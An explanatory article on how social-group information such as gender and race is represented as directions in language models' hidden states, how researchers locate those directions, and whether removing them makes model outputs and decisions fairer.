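# Demographic directions in language-model representations, and whether removing them reduces social bias

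## What are hidden states, demographic directions and social bias?

A demographic direction is a direction in a language model's internal vector space along which texts about two social groups, such as women and men, differ on average. Language models learn from human writing, in which some groups appear more often than others alongside particular jobs, abilities and character traits. The models learn these associations along with grammar and facts. For about a decade, researchers have tried to make language systems fairer by finding and removing such directions. To judge whether this works, we need to understand how a model stores information and be clear about what "bias" means.

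### From text to hidden states

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most current models use the transformer, a neural-network design from 2017. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes its stages in order. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and gives each one a number, so "cat" might become 1777. A lookup table replaces that number with a vector, an ordered list of numbers whose values the model learned in training. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in context from other tokens, so "bank" ends up with one vector in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats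 the process.

A hidden state, also called an activation or a representation, is the vector that a model computes for a token at a given layer. A model with 50 layers therefore computes 1,000 hidden states for a text of 20 tokens, not counting the vectors from the lookup table. Each vector contains a few hundred numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

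Layers do not overwrite the hidden state. Each takes the current vector as input, computes a new one and adds it on:

state after the layer = state before the layer + what the layer computed

This running sum, which starts from the token's original vector, is the residual stream. Attention and a small feed-forward network both add to it. Attention carries information from one token's position to another's, while the feed-forward network works on each position separately. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Information from a first name at the top of a CV can therefore remain through many layers, and attention can copy it to the position where the model produces its assessment of the applicant.

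A short technical note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, explains why an edit to the sum does not necessarily have a predictable effect on the output. If a researcher adds a vector at layer 10, every later layer receives a changed input and processes it non-linearly, so the final state is not just the old one plus the added vector. Such edits often work, but only experiments can establish that they do.

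### Directions, dot products and projections

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model's hidden states have only two coordinates, and that they average (4, 5) over texts about men and (1, 1) over texts about women. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by that length gives the demographic direction, u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

The dot product of a hidden state with u, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, measures how far the state lies along u. For the state h = (2, 1), this gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. The men's average scores 6.4 and the women's 1.4, so h is close to the women's average along u. The part of h that lies along u, called its projection onto u, is 2.0 × u = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting the projection from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with u is zero, so it contains no information about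 gender as u measures it.

Suppose the same model also represents professional seniority along w = (1, 0). The seniority score of h is 2.0 before the subtraction and 0.8 afterwards. The edit was meant to change only gender, but it also lowered seniority because u and w are not at right angles (their dot product is 0.6). This overlap between the directions of two concepts is called entanglement. If seniority lay along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to u, the score would be 1.0 both before and after. Braun gives a well-known example from older word vectors, in which taking "doctor", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "nurse", so changing the gender also lowers the professional rank.

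A group trait may need more than one direction. Several of them together span a demographic subspace, and the same arithmetic applies to each.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this takes for granted that a concept such as gender corresponds to a direction in the first place. That assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes it as a sum:

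f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here f(x) is the model's vector for the text x, each a is a fixed direction that represents one concept, and each z measures how strongly that concept is present in x. The number of concepts, M, may be very large, but only a few z values are nonzero for any one text.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects a good deal of support for the hypothesis and some clear exceptions. Researchers have found linear directions for gender, sentiment, truthfulness and political leaning in various models. But GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and several models place numbers on a spiral when they add. These exceptions refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute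 because any counterexample can count as one of the features that are not. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses rather than a single one.

Lee and colleagues instead propose that every such claim should name its model, layer, feature and dataset. Their best example comes from a small model of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers used its hidden states to predict whether a square held a black or a white piece, with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers instead had classifiers predict whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. The hidden states did represent the pieces linearly, but by player rather than by colour. Gender poses the same difficulty. One study of "gender directions" tests whether "king" can become "queen", while another looks at sentences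 about a nurse, and a direction that works for one may not work for the other.

A classifier like the one used on the Othello model is called a probe, which is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from hidden states. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden states while the model runs, to study or change its behavior. A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains information such as an applicant's race, but not that this information affects the model's answer. To test that, researchers have to intervene on the hidden states, as in steering, and observe the output.

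### Kinds of bias and ways to measure it

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) defines social bias as unequal treatment of social groups, or unequal results for them, when the cause lies in imbalances of power that have built up over history and are part of how society is organised. It divides the harms into representational and allocational. Representational harms, such as stereotyping, concern how a system portrays groups. A model does this kind of harm if it makes every nurse in its children's stories a woman. Allocational harms concern how resources and opportunities are distributed. A model does this kind of harm if it recommends fewer women for interviews than equally qualified men, even if everything it writes about women is respectful.

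Researchers disagree about how closely representational and allocational harms are connected. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes unequal allocation as a direct consequence of representational bias, while Gallegos and colleagues claim only that representational harms can perpetuate allocational ones. Weakening stereotyped associations would reliably make decisions fairer if those associations led directly to unequal decisions, but if they do so only occasionally, each decision task needs its own test.

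*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) separates intrinsic measures of bias, computed on the word vectors themselves, from extrinsic measures, computed on systems that use those vectors for a task such as detecting hate speech. A typical intrinsic measure checks whether the vectors for occupations lie nearer to the vector for "he" or the one for "she".

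*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) explains that modern language models have blurred the line between intrinsic and extrinsic measures. Many researchers now also count the probabilities that a model assigns to stereotyped sentences as intrinsic, although predicting words is itself a task. One could get the same figures with a method that looks extrinsic, by sampling thousands of completions and counting the male and female words. A workable convention is to call a measure intrinsic if it uses the hidden states or word probabilities of the bare language model, and extrinsic if it uses the output of a system doing a task. Extrinsic measures can still be unrealistic. Lum and colleagues observe that few users would ask a model to guess, from almost no information, whether a girl or a boy is better at mathematics, and a widely used question-answering test of bias consists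 of questions much like that.

### Three notions of a fair decision

When a system makes decisions about people, "fair" also needs a definition, and the common definitions conflict. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) discusses two of them using the example of a lender.

Demographic parity, or equal acceptance rates, requires that the same share of each group gets the loan: P(accept | group A) = P(accept | group B). Equal opportunity, the term Hardt et al. use for equal true-positive rates, requires that among people who would repay, the same share of each group gets the loan: P(accept | group A, would repay) = P(accept | group B, would repay).

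Suppose that 100 people from each group apply, and that 60 in group A and 30 in group B would repay. A lender with perfect foresight approves those 90 people. The true-positive rate is then 100% in both groups, but the acceptance rates are 60% and 30%. To equalise acceptance at 45%, the lender has to turn away 15 people in group A who would have repaid and approve 15 in group B who would default. Hardt and colleagues raise this objection to demographic parity. They also object that a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, so long as the percentages match.

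Equal true-positive rates also have a weakness, because they are calculated from recorded outcomes that may be inaccurate. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a city that predicts crime from arrest records. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, more residents there will have arrest records, even if they don't break the law more often. Equalising error rates measured against those records does not correct the distortion.

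Kusner and his co-authors therefore ask whether a decision about an individual would have been the same if that person had belonged to another group. Their test also changes everything that group membership causes, such as where the person lives, so it requires a causal model of society. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a simpler version, in which a loan applicant's race or gender changes and all other attributes stay constant. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) uses an easily run version for text, which swaps only the words that name a group and compares the outputs. The paper's baseline toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic, and "Some people are straight" 2%.

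The swap test, which requires a decision to stay the same when only the group signal changes, is not always the right standard. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a good classifier ought to treat them differently. Passing the test also doesn't imply that a classifier satisfies the other two notions. Garg and colleagues note that a classifier can pass the swap test and completely fail on equal error rates, or the reverse.

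Averages can also hide failures of the swap test. Researchers studying automated hiring commonly submit the same CV under different names and report the gap in interview rates, as in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). If changing the name turns five rejections into interviews and five interviews into rejections, the gap is zero, even though ten decisions depended on the name.

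Deleting the group label from the input does not guarantee any of the three. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. If members of one race also prefer red cars, they pay more without being worse drivers, even though the formula doesn't include race. Car colour is a proxy here, a feature that lets one infer an unstated group trait. CVs contain many proxies, and Karvonen and Marks found that naming a historically Black college was enough to shift models' hiring decisions.

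### The hypothesis in two steps

Editing hidden states is appealing in large part because of proxies for race, such as names, colleges and turns of phrase. If a model converts these into one internal signal for race, a single edit to that signal might remove the influence of all of them, including those that no one thought to delete from the text.

The idea rests on two claims. The first is that bias sits in directions where information about a group overlaps with ordinary meaning, such as competence or occupation. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) states a strict form of this claim for gender, that some subspace contains all of the gender-bias information in a set of vectors (the linear bias subspace hypothesis). The second is that separating those directions from the rest, or projecting them out as in the numerical example above, makes the system's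 outputs and decisions fairer.

The claim about behaviour can fail even if the claim about location is true. The model may never have used the direction for the decision, or later layers may recover the same information from proxies in the text. The edit may also remove meaning that the task needs, and a decision that becomes fairer by one of the three definitions can become less fair by another. Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from two versions of a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography, until a linear probe could do little better than guess the person's gender. The gap in true-positive rates between women and men fell by about a quarter in one version and hardly at all in the other. They concluded that the connection between readable gender and unequal treatment is "not clear cut".

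## How does a stereotype become fused with meaning inside a model?

A language model can learn from the same text that Maria is usually a woman's name and that nurses are usually women. Both are correlations between a word and a gender, and the statistics alone don't show that the second is a stereotype. Whether associating nurses with women does harm depends on how a system uses the association.

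### Spurious and relevant uses of a group trait

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when two things vary together by coincidence or because a third factor affects both, not because one causes the other. Machine-learning researchers seldom use this definition. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) examined 287 papers on the problem and found that only 12 took a causal view. The more common objections were that a correlation would not hold on new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), was harmful (80), or was one a human would not use (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness mostly reflects what developers expect of a model and is rarely a property of the data itself.

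For demographic traits, relevance to the task is the most practical standard, and a short equation makes it precise. A group trait is irrelevant if, once the relevant facts are fixed, learning the person's group does not change the right answer:

P(right answer | relevant facts, group) = P(right answer | relevant facts)

If the equation holds and a model's answer still changes with the group, the model is relying on a spurious correlation. This test requires holding the facts fixed. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, defines a spurious attribute without this condition, as one that does not predict the label. Gender would not count as spurious under that definition, because it does predict occupation in most text, which is why models pick it up.

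If someone asks a model whether a person called Maria is more likely to be a woman or a man, the model should use the correlation between names and gender, because the question is about gender. In a hiring decision, the relevant facts are skills and experience, and if two applicants match on these, gender doesn't help predict who can do the job. The right answer in hiring has to be defined by ability to do the job rather than by the employer's past decisions, which can be as distorted as the arrest records in Kusner and colleagues' example.

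In medical diagnosis, a patient's sex matters a great deal for suspected prostate cancer and not at all for reading a fracture off an X-ray. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so sex is informative when a model has little other information about the patient, but it should matter less once the model has a full account of the symptoms. The diagnosis rates may also partly reflect doctors' own assumptions. A general-purpose model needs gender for some of these tasks and should ignore it in others, so the presence of gender in its hidden states is not a fault in itself.

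### A toy model of a tilted direction

A model with two-dimensional hidden states is enough to show how a stereotype gets into a "gender direction". Let z be +1 for men and −1 for women, and let y be +1 for engineers and −1 for nurses. Half the people are men, and z and y agree 90% of the time, so 90% of the men are engineers and 90% of the women are nurses. The hidden state is

h = (z, y) + noise

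where the noise averages zero. This model keeps gender and occupation at right angles, so there is no entanglement in it.

Suppose a researcher now estimates the gender direction by subtracting the women's average state from the men's. The men's first coordinate averages 1, and their second averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The women's average is (−1, −0.8). The difference in means is (2, 1.6), which points about 39 degrees away from the gender axis, towards the occupation axis.

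Along this direction, scaled to length 1, a typical male engineer scores 1.41, a male nurse 0.16, a female engineer −0.16 and a female nurse −1.41. The male nurse scores much closer to the female engineer than to the male engineer, even though the direction is meant to represent gender. Deleting the direction would also delete some of the information about occupation.

If the researcher instead uses texts with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, the second coordinate averages zero for both groups and the difference in means is (2, 0). The model is the same in both cases, so the tilt came entirely from the choice of texts.

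The same correlation can also make a classifier rely on gender. Suppose the noise in each coordinate has variance 1, and a developer fits a least-squares predictor of occupation to the hidden states. On the 90% data, the predictor has a weight of 0.40 on the occupation coordinate and 0.24 on the gender coordinate, because the occupation signal is noisy and gender also helps predict occupation. Using gender makes the predictor more accurate on average but less accurate for male nurses and female engineers. On balanced data, the weight on gender is zero.

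### Correlated text, superposition and anisotropy

The most familiar explanation for why demographic and ordinary meaning mix is that they are correlated in text. In *Disentangling Biased Representations*, Qian, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that history and group stereotypes make certain traits and topics occur together in writing, as with "nurse" and female pronouns. In their account, the model computes its hidden states from that writing, so the states mix the two kinds of meaning, and the learned representations "inevitably create entangled feature spaces". The toy model shows that "inevitably" is too strong, since its two concepts agree 90% of the time and are still at right angles. The model's own directions overlap only if something makes overlap useful or unavoidable.

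One possible explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. In two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, so a third concept must overlap with at least one of the others. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) concludes that changing one feature inevitably disturbs others.

Which concepts overlap inside a model may depend on its training text. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on Wikipedia passages, each recorded only as a list of which of 10,000 common words it contained. The network had to compress each list into far fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. It learned overlapping directions for words that often appear together, such as "December" and "Christmas", because the presence of one then helps the network reconstruct the other. With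 200 dimensions, the words formed clear clusters by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights.

By the same reasoning, a model short of dimensions would give "nurse" and "she" overlapping directions. Balanced data would let a researcher estimate the gender direction correctly, but the overlap would remain, so moving a hidden state along that direction would still change how strongly it represents "nurse". Prieto and colleagues did not test social bias, and the closest link to it is a conjecture. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) switched off the neurons most associated with stereotypes in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, and found that this had little effect on how likely the models were to produce stereotypes. D'Souza suggests superposition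 as a possible reason but did not test for it.

Anisotropy is a different property, in which the vectors crowd into a narrow cone and even unrelated words point in nearly the same direction. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) measured it in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity between randomly chosen vectors was 0.06 in word2vec (an older set of word vectors), 0.82 in BERT and 0.997 in GPT-2.

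This matters for bias research because a common intrinsic measure, the Word Embedding Association Test, compares cosine similarities. For example, it can check whether European-American names are closer to pleasant words than African-American names are. Ono and colleagues ran ten such tests on seven models, before and after rescaling the vectors to spread evenly in all directions. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance, eight of them concerning race, and 10 gained it. In GPT-2, the effect size for the stereotype linking mathematics with men and the arts with women changed from −0.58, the reverse of the stereotype, to 0.69, which matches it.

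These are measurement errors in small, mostly old models, and they do not show that anisotropy creates stereotypes. If every hidden state in the toy model is given a third coordinate of 20, the cosine similarity between a typical male engineer and a typical female nurse rises from −1 to 0.99. But the shared coordinate cancels out in the difference in means, which only changes from (2, 1.6) to (2, 1.6, 0). Anisotropy also isn't clearly a defect. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) found that models performed better on their tasks when their vectors were spread *less* evenly, and *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) concludes that the best degree of evenness depends on the task.

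Direct evidence connects only one of the three, correlated text, to stereotyped directions. The oldest of that evidence comes from word vectors.

### The gender direction in word vectors

Before transformers, many language systems gave each word the same vector in every sentence. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word2vec vectors learned from Google News articles. They took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation among the differences.

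They then asked American crowd workers for one list of words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and another of words that carry a gender stereotype, such as "sewing". They classified each word by whether its vector lay closer to "she" or to "he". This was correct for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped ones, so the contrast between the two pronouns captured the stereotypes almost as well as the definitions.

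The same mixture appeared when Bolukbasi and colleagues used the direction to generate 150 analogies of the form "she is to x as he is to y". At least half of the ten raters judged 72 of them appropriate, including queen and king, and ovarian cancer and prostate cancer. At least half judged 29 to be stereotypes, including nurse and surgeon. Occupations' positions along the direction also correlated with crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped they were (a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match).

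A stereotype can enter word vectors even when the phrase that would state it is rare. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", since writers tend to leave out what they expect readers to assume. The word2vec vector for "nurse" still lies nearer to the female words, because word2vec draws on the wider range of contexts that words share. Simple counts of neighbouring words therefore do not explain the association.

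Gender associations can also link words that have no gender. "Receptionist" lies closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues calculate that gender accounts for 67% of its similarity to "softball". But "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male too, and they are similar for reasons unrelated to gender. Separating the two cases requires some judgement about which similarities are legitimate. The study shows that the vectors match common stereotypes, but because it did not vary the training text, it does not show which features of the text produced the match.

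### Race, ethnicity and gender cues in current models

In a current model, the hidden state for "nurse" depends on the rest of the sentence, so there is no single vector to inspect. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, looked for race and ethnicity in the final-layer hidden states of three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written toxic statements about minority groups, and C-REACT, a dataset of sentences from clinical notes. Some of the C-REACT sentences name the patient's race, and others only hint at it, for example by mentioning a Spanish interpreter.

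Linear probes were 75–78% accurate at identifying which of four groups a ToxiGen statement was about. With three groups in the clinical notes, accuracy was 90–94% for direct mentions and 76–82% for indirect ones. To see what the probes had learned, Hu and colleagues identified the vocabulary words that each probe's direction would make more likely.

For direct mentions, the words were mostly group labels, such as "Asian" and "African". For indirect mentions, the direction for White patients pointed to "Russia", "Moscow" and, in Llama, "Putin", because Russian is the most common language recorded for White patients in the dataset. This is the same tilt as in the toy model, but in a real system. A researcher who used that direction to measure "whiteness" would mostly be measuring references to Russia.

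Hu and colleagues next searched the last four layers for neurons, the units of a feed-forward network, which each add a fixed vector to the residual stream. They picked neurons whose vectors lined up with the probe directions and whose associated words clearly fitted the group. One Llama neuron corresponded to Chinese surnames. In all three models, a neuron linked to Native Americans also promoted words such as "colonial". A Qwen neuron promoted "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation". The researchers describe such associations as harmful, but a model also needs many of them to answer history questions, so finding them doesn't show that the model uses them to stereotype.

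In the study's causal test, the models had to infer a patient's race from the indirect notes. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Hu and colleagues then made selected neurons strongly suppress the mistaken label. Using the neurons found from direct mentions corrected about 80% of the targeted errors in Llama, 75% in Mistral and all of them in Qwen, although Qwen had made only 36 errors in total and Mistral 21. The neurons found from indirect mentions had weaker effects, which the researchers attribute to other parts of the network carrying the same cues. At the strongest setting, 63% of Qwen's answers were unusable. It is not very surprising that suppressing neurons that promote the word "Asian" makes a model answer "Asian" less often. Because the models were prompted for race, the test also does not show whether these neurons would affect a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation.

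In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) started from stereotyped answers instead of group labels. For prompts such as "___ are always too sensitive about things", they calculated how much each neuron widened the gap between the probabilities of "Women" and "Men". Silencing the neurons that widened such gaps the most reduced the score on a question-answering test of bias by 85% in Llama-3.1-8B, 26% in Olmo-3-7B and 22% in Gemma-3-4B. Silencing neurons chosen because they were active mainly on stereotyped sentences reduced it by only 20%, 5% and 1%. A neuron can apparently respond to a stereotype without having much influence on the answer. The score also falls whenever a model chooses "unknown" more often, so part of the 85% may be a general shift towards that option.

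Their results also suggest that models use some of the same neurons for stereotypes about different groups. The neurons for gender, nationality and social class bias overlapped most with those for other kinds of bias, including religion, age, disability and sexual orientation. Silencing neurons to reduce one bias may therefore alter others.

Gender seems to be easier to locate than race. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) studied both in three open-weight models using patching, which copies an internal activation from a model's run on one text into its run on another. Gender was concentrated in the feed-forward layers, and patching there reliably changed the gender of patients in case descriptions the models wrote. Race was more spread out, and patching controlled it only partly. In an earlier version of the study,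 on OLMo-7B-Instruct, patching in an activation from the word "prostate" also changed the pronouns the model used for people in various professions. A gender signal that is relevant in medicine therefore also affected how the model described people's jobs, where gender is irrelevant.

Patching gender also shifted the models' predictions of a patient's risk of depression, so the models were using gender to predict that risk. Whether that use is spurious depends on what other information the models had about the patient.

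## How do researchers find a demographic direction?

Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction by comparing pairs of words, and Hu and colleagues took race directions from the weights of their probes. At least three other methods are common. All of these methods start from examples that a researcher has sorted by group, so the result depends on the examples as well as the model. Two methods can also give different directions for the same trait.

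### Difference in means

The simplest method needs two sets of texts that differ only in the group they signal. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan and county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token, where the model chooses between approval and denial, and averaged the differences over all N pairs:

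μ = (1/N) × sum of (h_Black − h_White)

This gives one vector per layer. The financial facts are the same in both applications, so they largely cancel out and don't skew the vector the way unbalanced texts do. But matching can't remove other information that the group signal carries. Karvonen and Marks, who used college names to signal race in some of their tests, acknowledge that a college may also signal prestige or region. A first name can likewise suggest age or social class.

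Some researchers also scale the difference. Karvonen and Marks averaged hidden states over all token positions, subtracted one group's average from the other's, and divided each coordinate of the result by that coordinate's standard deviation. Suppose two groups differ by (10, 1) on average, and the standard deviations are 100 and 1. Without scaling, the direction points almost entirely along the first coordinate, even though a gap of 10 is small compared with that coordinate's ordinary variation. Scaling gives (0.1, 1), which points almost entirely along the second. Karvonen and Marks scaled the difference because it reduced the damage their edits did to the Gemma-3 models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

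### Principal components of paired differences

Researchers need only a short list of word pairs to find a demographic direction in older word vectors. They subtract one word's vector from the other's in each pair, then apply principal component analysis to the differences. This finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary next most, and so on.

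Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that the differences between paired words are not all parallel because the words differ in more than gender. "Man" is also a verb, "grandfather" can mean exempting someone from a new regulation, and each pair has its own stereotypes. Combining pairs reduces the influence of any one word's peculiarities. To check that their dominant direction was not due to chance, the researchers ran the same analysis on sets of ten random vectors. The components' shares of the variance then declined gradually instead of dropping sharply after the first.

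Standard principal component analysis can miss the direction that the pairs share, because it first subtracts the average of their differences. For example, two pairs might have the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), which share the part (2, 0). Without the subtraction, the first component is (1, 0), which accounts for 80% of their total squared length. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first component becomes (0, 1), the direction in which the pairs differ. Taking the plain average of the differences avoids this problem. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) does this with five pairs, after scaling every word vector to length 1.

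The choice of pairs matters too. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022) found that word lists from different papers, meant to measure the same bias, gave highly inconsistent results. It also shuffled the pairings, and in a few cases the first component explained more of the variation with shuffled pairs than with the original ones. A dominant first component therefore doesn't prove that the direction represents gender.

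### The weights of a linear probe

A probe needs labelled texts but not matched ones. Hu and colleagues trained theirs on final-layer hidden states, averaged over all tokens, to compute

P(race = c) = softmax(Wᵀh + b)_c

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. Each column of W contains the weights for one group, and the researchers used that column as the group's direction. With only two groups, a single set of weights is enough. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes, on a Dutch BERT model's vectors for gendered words. It repeated this at successive points in the model's training to follow how the gender direction developed.

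The direction that best separates two groups can differ from the direction between their averages. For example, suppose the average representations for two genders differ by (2, 0), and both coordinates contain noise of equal variance with a correlation of 0.8. The best linear probe for gender then has weights proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting part of the second coordinate cancels some of the noise in the first. But an edit along these weights would also change the second coordinate, whose average is the same for both groups.

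### Distributed alignment search

The methods above compare hidden states without measuring how those states affect the model's output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. This method looks for a subspace that, when altered, changes the output in a specified way. Nguyen and Tan (2025) applied it to race in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, using made-up university and job applicants whose names suggested one of four groups.

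The method works with pairs of texts, a target and a source. Suppose the target is an application from Connor and the source is one from Lakesha, with different qualifications. The researcher runs the model on both and replaces the target's hidden state with

h′ = (I − P) h_target + P h_source

where P projects a vector onto the candidate subspace S, and I leaves a vector unchanged. The formula keeps the part of Connor's state outside S and inserts the part of Lakesha's state inside it. If S is the single direction u = (0.6, 0.8), the target is (2, 1) and the source is (4, 5), the first part is (0.8, −0.6), the second is (3.84, 5.12), and the new state is (4.64, 4.52). It now scores 6.4 along u, just as the source does.

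If S represents race and nothing else, the swap should have the same effect as changing the name on Connor's application to Lakesha. So the researcher makes that change in the text, runs the unedited model and records its answer, y. The search then looks for the subspace that minimises

sum over all pairs of −log Q_S(y)

where Q_S(y) is the probability of y after the swap. Gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks, adjusts the subspace while the model's own weights stay fixed. Because the source applicant has different qualifications, a subspace that also carries grades or experience will often produce the wrong answer.

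The measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test pairs for which the swap gives the same answer as changing the name:

IIA = (number of pairs where the two answers match) / (number of pairs)

Nguyen and Tan balanced the answers in their data, so guessing would score about 50%. In Gemma 2B, the best subspaces reached 85% accuracy for university admissions and 84% for hiring, both at the final token of the prompt. At the last token of the name, accuracy was at most 66%. In LLaMA 3.2 3B, the best accuracy was 72%.

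These subspaces were large, with 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of LLaMA's 3,072. The researchers chose those sizes because they worked best for reducing bias. The original method requires the researcher to find the size by trial and error. A later version, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it during the search.

A search with this much freedom can find a subspace that works for the wrong reason. Geiger and colleagues tested the method on untrained networks with random weights, which performed no better than chance on the task. The search could not raise interchange intervention accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because the larger networks had more random structure to exploit.

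Another of their experiments shows that a perfect score doesn't establish what a subspace represents. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, they found a subspace that seemed to store whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Its accuracy was 100%, but they could split it almost perfectly into two parts that each stored the identity of one word. By the same reasoning, a "race subspace" could partly store individual names, so tests should include names that were not in the training data.

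Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a subtler error. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state differs between two groups, but later layers do not use it. The second coordinate can change the answer, but it is normally zero in both groups, so the source is (1, 0) and the target is (−1, 0). Swapping along either coordinate alone does not affect the answer. Swapping along the diagonal between them turns the target into (0, 1), which changes the answer through a pathway the model does not normally use for this purpose. Makelov and colleagues found such cases inside the feed-forward layers of real models, and argue that they are less likely in the residual stream, where Nguyen and Tan searched.

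### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature has a fixed direction and a strength that varies with the text. The researcher ranks these features by how closely they are linked to a group and picks the top ones, rather than computing a new direction. This requires labelled prompts and an autoencoder trained for the model being studied.

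Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared two rankings in Gemma-2 models, which had to match names and professions with demographic groups. The first ranking used the correlation between a feature's strength and a label for the group. The second used attribution, an estimate of how much the feature contributes to the answer:

effect = log p(answer with the feature) − log p(answer with the feature set to zero)

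Measuring each feature's effect on the output exactly would take a separate run for every feature, so the researchers approximated it from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each feature.

The two rankings can place different features at the top. Shan and Mueller expected correlated features to respond to a group in the input, and high-attribution features to affect the probability of the answer. A feature that makes the word "female" more likely after any prompt could therefore rank high on attribution without responding to anything about the person described. A correlated feature might not affect the answer at all.

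The dictionary may also lack a suitable feature. Tripathy and Buckmann ranked features at four layers of Gemma-3-12B by how much they varied with the race suggested by the applicant's name, after controlling for the financial facts. None of the top features had a recognisable racial meaning, although adding the difference in means at some layers changed the model's decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the information about race may be spread over many features, or that a dictionary of about 16,000 features was too small to isolate it.

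### Information that is present but unused

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, gives several reasons why a successful probe does not show that a model uses the information. The probe may have learned something merely correlated with the trait, like the references to Russia in Hu and colleagues' clinical notes. Later layers may never use the information. A flexible enough probe can also fit noise. One safeguard is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If the probe still does well, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the hidden states.

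A failed probe doesn't prove that gender information is absent, either. Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, applied Ravfogel and colleagues' erasure method to BERT's vectors. A linear probe's accuracy at telling masculine-leaning from feminine-leaning words fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, about chance. But the correlation between a word's original gender bias and the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.64 to 0.60.

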